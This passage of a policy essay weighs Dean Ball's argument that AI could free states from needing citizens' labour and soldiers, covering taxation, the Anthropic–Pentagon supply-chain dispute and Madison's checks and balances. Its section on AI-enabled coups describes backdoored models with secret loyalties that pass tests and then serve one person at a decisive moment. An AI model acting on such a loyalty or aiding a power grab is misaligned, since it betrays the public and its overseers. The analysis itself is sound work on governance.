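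Labour's share therefore tends to zero, but Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In an efficient economy they would leave the zone only if their work was worth at least as much outside it. The argument can fail if people and machines compete for something scarce, such as land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of these too. Individual workers could still lose a great deal, especially if a new program suddenly made their skills easy to replace.

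The formula also implies that labour would lose bargaining power. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working. People and machines depend on each other, so losing one makes the other less useful. He writes that "we would not be missed" in his automated economy, where their contributions add up instead. If labour's share were 1% and every worker went on strike, output would fall by 1%.

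Both premises are open to doubt. If machines could never do one important bottleneck task, the people who did it would become more valuable as the economy grew and would have enormous bargaining power. If computing power stopped growing, labour's share would settle above zero.

Restrepo gives no date for any of this. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, using a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so eight billion brains would have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. The comparison is rough, because companies have added a lot of computing power since 2023 and AI may need much more or much less than a brain to do the same job.

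### Replacing taxes on wages

To see how the change would affect a government's budget, suppose that GDP is 100, of which workers earn 60 and the owners of capital 40. The government takes 20% of wages and 10% of capital income, for a total of 16, three-quarters of it from wages. The numbers are invented, but they roughly resemble those of the US federal government, which gets most of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes.

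The table shows two possible futures. In both, the government still takes 20% of wages and wants to keep its revenue at 16% of GDP.

| | Wages | Capital income | Tax rate needed on capital income | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 40 | 10% | 75% |
| Same GDP, lower wages | 20 | 80 | 15% | 25% |
| GDP ten times larger, same wages | 60 | 940 | 15.7% | 7.5% |

The last row is closest to Restrepo's model, in which total wages don't fall but everything else grows faster. The tax rate on capital would have to rise by about half, but it would still be lower than the rate workers pay now. If the government wanted only its old budget of 16, it could abolish taxes on wages and tax capital income at 1.7%. In theory, then, Ball is right that a state could do without taxes on labour.

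In practice, the owners of capital would resist. They could move profits abroad, build their next data centre in another country, or spend money to defeat the politicians who proposed the tax. A government that relied on a few AI companies for revenue would still not be free to do as it liked. Most people would lose their bargaining power, as Ball fears, but the government would have to bargain with the companies instead.

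### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026, three months before Ball started work there, OpenAI proposed moving taxes from labour to capital in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper. OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "early and exploratory", and the paper had received more than 400 responses by June. Its suggestions include higher taxes on corporate income, on capital gains "at the top" and on "sustained AI-driven returns" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, the aim is to keep programmes such as Social Security funded in the long term.

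OpenAI also suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, regardless of wealth. A separate article in Fortune (2026) describes the fund as nationally managed, with AI companies providing some of the initial money. The Decoder notes that OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to work out the financing. Restrepo mentions the similar option of treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

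Such a fund would protect people's income better than it would protect their bargaining power. People would depend on the government for the money, which is the same weakness Kulveit and colleagues saw in taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income.

Still, income gives people some power. People who can live without a wage can afford to strike, go to court or campaign against the government. A payment that goes to everyone on the same terms is also harder to use as patronage than a government job, because officials can't easily take it away from one troublesome person. And voters tend to punish politicians who cut payments that voters rely on. But this last protection works only while elections can still remove a government, so it would be better to set up a fund before people lose their other forms of leverage.

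Much would depend on who controlled the fund's shares. If officials voted them, the government would gain influence over the AI industry as well as part of its profits. This would bring it closer to the position of governments that had nationalised their oil industries, where Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy. If citizens held and voted the shares themselves, control would be more widely spread, although a legislature could still change the rules.

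A university librarian makes a related criticism in Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*. The librarian praises OpenAI for admitting that the welfare state could break if income moved from labour to capital, but finds almost nothing in OpenAI's paper about antitrust or the concentration of chips, cloud services and data, and calls the result "redistribution without restructuring". This is a little harsh, since OpenAI also proposes to give workers a voice in how their employers use AI and to make basic AI access widely available. But workers have less influence if their employer no longer needs them, and access to a company's model gives people no control over the company.

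### Where the comparison with oil fails

Differences between oil and AI make Ball's scenario less likely. A government can seize an oilfield because its owners can't move it. Data centres are also hard to move, but their chips soon become outdated and the owners can put the next ones in another country. Capturing AI profits would therefore be harder for a government than capturing oil profits was for the oil states, unless other governments imposed similar taxes.

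Oil states also sell most of their oil to foreigners, so they can stay rich while the rest of their economy does badly. AI companies in a large country would probably sell much of their output at home. Their profits, and the taxes on them, would depend on a working domestic economy with courts, power grids and customers who can pay. This would give the government a reason to keep the economy healthy, though not necessarily to preserve its citizens' influence.

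Other differences make AI more dangerous than oil. Drago and Laine point out that AI could replace workers throughout the economy. Another difference is that a ruler who wants to control people with oil money has to pay other people to do it. The patronage in oil states is a sign that their rulers still fear their people, or at least need some of them. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but found no link between oil and the share of the workforce serving in them. However much a government spent, its soldiers could still refuse orders.

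## The Anthropic dispute and armed force without willing soldiers

Hume's remark about opinion comes from "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), one of his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*. The essay asks why the many submit so easily to the few when the governed are always stronger. Hume thought even despots depended on opinion. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome could drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men", by their opinion.

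When Ball quotes Hume, he inserts the word "popular" before "opinion". This suits a democracy, but it changes Hume's point about despots. In Hume's example, only the guards' opinion matters, not the subjects', and the guards may not care about the public at all. Rome's praetorian guards murdered several emperors, and in 193 AD they auctioned the throne. A ruler's need for willing soldiers protects ordinary people only if the soldiers are unwilling to harm them.

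Automated force would remove the check in either case. Hume thought people obey a government because they expect to benefit from it or believe it has a right to rule. Soldiers can stop believing either, but a machine's obedience doesn't depend on such beliefs. The ruler would still need engineers to build and maintain the machines, and the engineers could refuse too, but a few thousand of them are much easier to pay, watch or replace than an army.

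### When soldiers refuse

The best-known evidence that soldiers' refusal matters comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns usually attracted more people, so soldiers were more likely to have friends or relatives in the crowd. Campaigns did much better when part of the security forces defected, though this is probably partly because soldiers are more willing to abandon a government that already looks beaten.

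In Moscow in August 1991, soldiers refused to attack while the outcome of a coup was still undecided. Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned to storm the building, with a KGB special unit called Alpha in a leading role. They controlled most of the Soviet state but could not find enough men willing to fire on the crowd. Alpha's officers would not attack, other commanders stalled, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

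A refusal stops a ruler only when he can't quickly find someone else to do the job. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square, but the army removed him and other officers carried out the attack.

The state's need for soldiers may also have helped the public win rights over time. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies become more equal when the state needs a larger share of its people to fight. Britain gave almost all adult men the vote in 1918, near the end of the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. But the Soviet Union also had an enormous army and never held free elections under Stalin, so mass service doesn't produce democracy by itself.

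The history of mass armies is also somewhat reassuring. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute the rise of these armies largely to railways, which could move and supply huge numbers of troops, and their decline to weapons that could strike accurately from a distance. Most rich democracies stopped needing millions of soldiers decades ago, and their citizens kept the vote. This counts against the idea that people lose their rights as soon as the army needs fewer of them. It is weaker evidence about an army that needs almost nobody, because even a small professional force is made up of people who can refuse orders.

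### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought examine what could happen if AI removed this need for cooperation. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. This makes their account broader than Ball's, which is mostly about the state.

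They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty during development that later users would find hard to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

A secret loyalty in an AI model would have no close equivalent in a human army. A plotter who wants to corrupt 10,000 soldiers has to approach many of them, and any of them may report him. But if someone trained an AI model to behave normally in tests and serve one person at a decisive moment, all 10,000 copies of it could switch sides at once. If the model had instead learned to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, which could help the public. Either way, obedience would depend on whoever trained the model, rather than on thousands of soldiers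 deciding separately.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson described three ways to take power. Plotters could subvert an existing army that had come to rely on AI. A private group could build an AI-controlled force. Or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his office, perhaps without using force. Building a private force looks hardest, because a group would need to make or buy many weapons before anyone stopped it. An elected leader would need the least new hardware, since he would already command the army and the civil service.

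Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to make and enforce rules against misuse, test their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would prevent any single company from controlling the whole army, but it would also let a government turn to one supplier when another refused, as the US government did in February 2026.

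### How far armies and police have automated

No army could do without soldiers in 2026. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after losing contact with the operator, but people still choose most targets, launch the drones and hold the ground. A 2023 US Defense Department directive does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

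Police have automated surveillance more than the use of force. Software can search camera footage and match faces, and some American police departments send drones to emergency calls, but officers still make the arrests. The surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues warned about could therefore weaken the public's bargaining power well before robots replace police officers.

So far, militaries have mostly used general-purpose AI models to help people plan and direct operations. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support its operations in the Iran war. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99% of the workforce in the military, government and private companies, including soldiers and police. Present weapons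 are not close to that level of automation.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits after delivering it, so at that stage the limits were close to what Madison called parchment barriers.

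In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. He offered to help the department change suppliers.

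On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and stop the rest of the government and its defence contractors from working with it. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Anthropic as an intolerable danger and the second treats Claude as essential to national security.

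Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

The department did have a reason to worry about interference, because no commander would want to call a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),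 media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In an internal memo that later became public, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". If Altman's description is right, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic for requesting. Anthropic had insisted on limits that went further than the law, whereas OpenAI may have promised only what the law already required.

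Like General Xu's superiors, Hegseth could turn to others. He had told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The comparison has limits, since Anthropic was declining to sell a product, not refusing an order to fire on a crowd. But its refusal couldn't by itself stop the government from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

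### Ball's criticism

Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, publicly opposed the government. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports that he saw the attack on Anthropic as part of a larger decline and called it a "death rattle of the old republic". On March 2, he published his essay on the dispute, *Clawed* (2026), which opens with an account of his father's death.

Ball also joined a court brief supporting Anthropic on March 12, together with his think tank, Patel and others, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief in a personal capacity. Their support for a competitor is a small sign that engineers might sometimes refuse, as soldiers have. Less than four months later, Ball joined OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon when Anthropic would not.

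### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth made separate designations under two laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, and on August 27 ruled against it. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms didn't meet this definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it.

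Lin's evidence that the designation was punishment is strong. The department wrote its four-page justification after Hegseth had announced the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here", which suggests he didn't believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Lin also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model it had already delivered, and the government stopped relying on the claim that it could. She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not that it could forbid every military contractor to deal with Anthropic.

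The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law on September 25 by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions didn't matter. Anthropic might be unable to change a delivered model, but it would also train the new versions the military would eventually need. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

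The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, but they disagreed with her about the government's motives. The majority's account explains why a military might keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's better explains the order to boycott Anthropic.

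Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against deception and sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. Her warning matters for Ball's argument because a government that can punish refusal this severely will probably face fewer refusals. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

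Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, Anthropic is protected from the wider boycott but remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them.

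Michael was still defending the exclusion on November 20, when he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevented the military from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. Lin described a much narrower dispute, in which Anthropic had given up all but two restrictions.

### Leaving refusal to a company

Patel opposed the designation, but he makes the best case against giving a company the soldier's power to refuse. He imagines Elon Musk reserving a right to cut off the military's access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war. That condition would let a businessman decide whether the country could fight, even though it sounds reasonable. Patel says he might have refused Anthropic's terms himself if he had been defence secretary.

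A company's veto also differs from a soldier's. The soldiers who refused in Moscow each decided separately, and none gained control of the army by refusing. A company's chief executive can decide for every copy of its model. The public didn't elect him and can't vote him out, and he may have commercial reasons for his choice. If armies relied on one such company, its veto would itself concentrate power.

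Anthropic's actual demand was more modest. The company stated its restrictions before the military used the product, it could not switch Claude off, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Governments routinely accept conditions from suppliers. Critics asked whether Wiblin (2026) was being hypocritical in opposing the Pentagon after years of calling for more government oversight of AI companies. The two positions are consistent, because someone can want public rules that bind every AI company and still object when officials try to ruin one company over a contract.

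Patel also doubts that the government would always win such a fight. If AI becomes part of almost everything a technology company makes, a company that has to choose between its AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract may give up the contract. As with taxes on AI profits, power would pass to the AI companies rather than the public.

### Leaving refusal to the law

"All lawful uses" would leave the decision to Congress and the courts, which is the most democratic answer in principle because voters choose the legislators. American military law already applies a similar rule to soldiers, who must disobey clearly illegal orders. But somebody has to recognise an illegal order when it is given. If an AI system carries out whatever its operator calls lawful, the operator makes that judgment.

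The dispute also shows how long courts can take. Lin blocked the boycott within a month, which is fast for a court, and her order held for the rest of the case. But the final rulings took about six months, and the appeal continues. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case, partly because it didn't want to manage military purchasing during a war. A coup may succeed or fail within three days, and its leaders would probably also claim an emergency.

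Amodei's point about surveillance reveals another gap. The law may allow an official to look at a person's public posts or buy data about their movements because doing this for everyone once took far too many people. AI can remove that practical limit without anyone changing the law. Congress could write new limits, but until it did, a promise to obey the law would protect people less than it used to.

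### Leaving refusal to the model

Anthropic has also tried to make the model itself refuse. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to think and behave. In it, Anthropic shares Ball's worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have needed. It wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

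Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or through fraud and force, whether courts, voters and the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. These are sensible tests, but a model may lack the facts to apply them. Alpha's officers knew that a crowd surrounded the parliament, but a model that plans fuel deliveries or sorts a list of phone numbers might never learn that it was helping with a coup. A dishonest operator could also tell it that the protesters were armed.

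Anyone who can retrain the model could also remove its refusals. When Anthropic published the constitution, the company said that it covered the general models offered to the public and that some specialised models didn't fully fit the constitution. The passage may therefore not apply to every version a government uses.

Hegseth's complaint about a private veto applies more strongly here than to the contract. Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so it decides what counts as an illegitimate seizure of power. Its promise that Claude should refuse Anthropic too is worth having, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the training worked. Davidson and colleagues propose audits for secret loyalties, which would help, particularly if the auditors didn't work for Anthropic.

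The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this kind of refusal riskier for a supplier. If training Claude to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, a department could use the same reasoning to treat a model that refuses to help with a coup as a supply-chain risk. A model would be easier to exclude the more closely its behavior matched that of the officers in Moscow.

Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring every military AI system to refuse the same short list of orders, such as to attack the legislature or stop an election. Elected representatives would then write the list, and a president couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers. The rule would work only if people outside the chain of command could test the systems and keep anyone from retraining them in secret.

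## The United States Constitution and Madison's remedy

A law listing the orders that every military AI system must refuse would itself be a parchment barrier unless somebody could enforce it and wanted to. Madison faced the same problem in the winter of 1788, when he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay were writing the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the Constitution. Ball takes much of his remedy from these essays, though he reads them loosely. The Constitution's later history only partly supports the remedy.

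### What Madison meant by parchment barriers

Most of the first state constitutions described the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts, and required each to keep to its own. In *The Federalist 48*, published on February 1, 1788, Madison argued that this had not worked. He feared the legislature most. He thought the states' founders had worried so much about kings that they forgot an elected assembly could also gather all power.

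A legislature's powers are broad and hard to define, so it can hide an encroachment inside a complicated law. A governor or a judge who oversteps is easier to catch. The legislature also raises the money and strongly influences pay in the other branches.

Madison took his evidence from two states. One was Virginia, whose constitution declared that the three branches must be separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, wrote that the legislature nevertheless decided cases that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. Judges and officials could hardly resist, because the legislature controlled their salaries and, in some cases, their jobs. Jefferson thought 173 despots could be as oppressive as one, even if the voters had chosen them.

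Pennsylvania's Council of Censors met in 1783 and 1784 to find out whether anyone had broken the state constitution. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, changed judges' salaries and taken over executive powers. The executive had often broken the constitution too. Madison excused this, mostly on the grounds that the war had made it necessary or the legislature had approved. His excuse is a little convenient, because Pennsylvania is better evidence that officials ignore written limits than that legislatures are the worst offenders.

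Two states are also a small sample, and Jefferson had a grievance against Virginia's legislature, which had ordered an inquiry into his conduct as governor. But both parties on the Pennsylvania council accepted most of the facts. Madison added in Federalist No. 50 that he had never heard of the council's findings changing what the legislature did.

Madison asked whether it was enough "to mark with precision the boundaries of these departments" and then rely on those boundaries. Ball's epigraph replaces the words about departments with an ellipsis, so "these parchment barriers" could mean any written limit on power, including a citizen's rights. The epigraph also doesn't show that Madison was warning mainly about elected representatives.

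Madison later applied the phrase to bills of rights as well, writing to Jefferson in October 1788 that majorities in every state had violated these "parchment barriers." The following June he nevertheless proposed the amendments that became the federal Bill of Rights. By then he thought a text could help if particular people had a reason to act on it. He expected judges to see themselves as the guardians of those rights, and state legislatures to watch for violations.

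### Means and motives

The remedy in *The Federalist 51*, published five days after No. 48, is to give the people who run each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. Most scholars attribute the essay to Madison, though Hamilton also claimed it.

The means are legal powers such as the president's veto or the Senate's right to reject his nominees. The motive comes from the office itself, because people who hold power want to protect it, even if they aren't especially virtuous. If a president spends money that Congress has refused him, even members who like the project have a reason to object, because control over spending is a large part of what makes their seats worth having. They can hold hearings, refuse his next request or remove him.

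Madison wanted each branch to have as little say as possible over the appointments and pay of the others. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured strengthening the executive and splitting the legislature into two houses elected in different ways. Dividing power between the states and the national government added what he called a "double security". He also thought that in a large country with many interests and religious sects, a majority would seldom unite to oppress everyone else.

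Madison called the Constitution's checks and balances "auxiliary precautions". They supplemented the primary control on a government, its "dependence on the people", by which he meant elections. On Ball's argument, elections could lose their force once the state no longer needed people's labour. The checks and balances would then have to restrain the government without them.

The Constitution's checks between branches and states have a poor record of protecting people excluded from power. The first census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people, more than a sixth of the population. Branches and states checked one another for over seventy years while slavery continued, and the independence of the states helped slaveholders defend it.

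### Newton and the solar system

Ball writes that the Founders modelled the balance of power on Newtonian mechanics, and that America's founding documents are full of "orbits" and "spheres". Neither word appears in the Declaration of Independence or the Constitution.

His claim fits the debates around the Constitution better. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The American Revolution's Overlooked Influence?* (2026), John Dickinson of Delaware told the Constitutional Convention that the states, like planets, should "move freely in their proper orbits", while Madison worried that they would "continually fly out" of them. Epoch Times' *The ideas that formed the Constitution, Part 17* (2023) gives more examples, including one from Charles Carroll of Maryland, who praised the balance between the three branches and then compared the states and the national government to planets that attract and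 repel one another.

Most of these comparisons are about the states and the Union, and have less to do with ambition checking ambition inside a government. *Our federal sun* (2018) finds that politicians kept applying them to the states and the Union in the decades after the founding. In Nos. 48 and 51, "sphere" means an area of authority or the size of a country. Madison probably just meant a whirlpool when he wrote of the legislature's "vortex", though Descartes had used vortices to explain how planets move, a theory Newton rejected.

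Woodrow Wilson made a stronger version of Ball's claim and drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Constitutional Government in the United States* (1908), he called the American system "a sort of unconscious copy of the Newtonian theory of the universe" and thought this was its weakness. He argued that a government was a living thing, "accountable to Darwin, not to Newton", and that no living thing could survive if its organs worked against each other. He wanted the president to lead. In *What Is Progress* he went further, saying that the Newtonian theory was visible on every page of the *Federalist*, a claim that No. 51 alone disproves.

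The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen attacked this reading in *Science and the Founding Fathers* (1995). According to Kirkus Reviews, he found that Madison's scientific metaphors were mostly medical. John Adams did appeal to Newton's laws of motion, but Cohen thought he had confused them with the rules for bodies in equilibrium. Cohen concluded that science gave the debate "a source of metaphors" (quoted in Diagonal Argument, *Science and the Founding Fathers*, 2021). Ball also uses the word "metaphors", so they differ partly in emphasis, but Ball makes physics sound more like a blueprint than Cohen's evidence supports.

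The solar system is also an odd model for Ball's purpose. The sun contains more than 99% of the system's mass, and the planets do little to restrain it. A dominant centre suits his argument against the most radical decentralisation, but a political system with one would fail his own test that no actor should dominate the rest.

Ball's argument depends on incentives and would be just as strong without Newton. A machine would be a better comparison. The English pamphleteer John Trenchard wrote in 1698 that government was "a mere piece of clockwork". He argued that if its makers gave rulers and ruled the same interest, a rogue would be hanged as naturally as a clock strikes twelve. That is close to Ball's point that today we would talk about incentives and game theory.

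### Parties instead of branches

Madison's incentives have not worked quite as he expected. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006) that political parties soon displaced the rivalry between branches. A member of Congress usually gains more from a successful president of the same party than from defending the powers of Congress. The branches therefore check each other more strongly when different parties control them. One of their proposals was to give the minority party its own tools for overseeing the executive.

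New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists cases in which Congress acted against a president of the other party. Democratic Congresses investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair under Republican presidents. Republicans impeached Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton, and a Democratic House impeached Donald Trump twice.

Shared party loyalty weakens Madison's mechanism a great deal but hasn't abolished it. The episodes above are famous cases, not a count of every investigation, and there are exceptions. In 1937 Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate and still defeated Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. In July 2025 a Republican Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. The law professor Elinson uses the Trump and Clinton impeachments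 and fights over immigration, health care and Social Security to argue that divisions within a party matter as well as divisions between parties.

### Why written limits sometimes hold

It is still puzzling that powerful people obey a constitution at all. A review in Jotwell points out that American presidents don't extend their own terms or jail all their opponents, although a piece of paper can't physically stop them. People often compare a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast at his own request. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asked what serves as the ropes in politics.

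His answer relies mostly on self-interest. Everyone benefits from knowing who holds which office and how to settle a dispute, even when they dislike a particular result. A party that breaks the rules while in power has to fear its opponents doing the same after the next election. And many groups have spent years learning to get what they want through the existing institutions, so they would lose a lot if those institutions collapsed. Chafetz, another law professor, replied that this leaves out morality, because some officials feel a duty to accept their community's decisions.

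In 1952, for example, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no authority to do it, and he gave the mills back the same day, even though he commanded the army and the Court had no soldiers. His party controlled Congress, and he and Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, so party rivalry doesn't explain the result. Truman probably thought both that defiance would hurt him too much and that it would be wrong.

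Levinson's reasons apply to rulers who expect to need other people's cooperation or to lose power one day. They would be weaker in the future that Ball fears, because a ruler with automated soldiers and officials would need less cooperation and have less reason to fear losing power. The moral duty Chafetz describes might survive, but then everyone's freedom would depend on the ruler's character.

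In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg examined which written rights governments respect. They compared constitutional rights around the world with governments' behaviour over several decades, and added survey experiments and case studies of countries including Poland, Russia and Tunisia. Constitutional rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to practise a religion, join a union or form a party, were associated with better protection in practice. Rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture, generally were not.

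Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is close to Madison's. A church or a union has members, money and lawyers, and it suffers directly when a government violates its rights. A person tortured by the police often has no such support. Countries with strong unions may also be more likely to write union rights into their constitutions, so the text may matter less than the comparison suggests. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow down a determined government but don't stop it.

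This is of practical use to Ball's team because it suggests that a right to use AI would last longer if organisations depended on it. But unions would lose much of their strength if AI made strikes harmless. Churches, parties and professional associations might keep their strength longer.

### Who could check whom over AI

Rival labs can restrain one another by taking each other's customers and staff, publishing flaws in each other's models, and lobbying for rules that would hurt a competitor. They do this when it serves their own interests, so competition can stop one lab from dominating the others but does little to stop them from agreeing on something that is bad for everyone else.

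Congress has the strongest legal powers. It can pass laws, demand documents and refuse to fund an agency's use of AI. But it may lack the motive to use these powers, since members of the president's party often prefer to protect him. The states have fewer powers but are more independent. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and no leading lab can easily give up its business in California.

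The national government has been trying to limit the states' regulation of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order as protecting companies from costly and inconsistent state laws. The order told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, expected Congress to attempt another moratorium after the November elections. If Congress succeeded, one half of Madison's double security would largely disappear from AI policy.

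Courts can stop a government or a company from breaking the law, but only after somebody sues. Different courts can also reach opposite results, as two did in the Anthropic dispute. Courts rely on US marshals to enforce their orders, and the marshals belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. If the executive branch were automated, enforcement would depend on whether the machines obeyed the court.

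Foreign governments can set conditions for selling AI in their markets. A few also control essential supplies. The Dutch government decides where ASML may export its most advanced chipmaking machines, which no other company makes. These governments have good reasons to resist American dominance, but little reason to protect Americans from their own government or companies.

Users can switch to another model, and many can vote. But losing one customer has almost no effect on a company with hundreds of millions of others, and Chilton and Versteeg's findings suggest that individuals who are not organized defend themselves poorly. Users would have more influence through employers, unions or consumer groups that could negotiate for many people at once.

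These actors could also come to depend on the same AI. If members of Congress, federal agencies and judges all used one company's model to draft laws, plan operations and summarise cases, a bias in that model would affect all of them. Madison wanted each branch to have "a will of its own", which would be hard to keep if every branch took its advice from the same model. Davidson and colleagues propose that the military use several independent suppliers, and this would make at least as much sense for the branches of government.

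### The White House Accord

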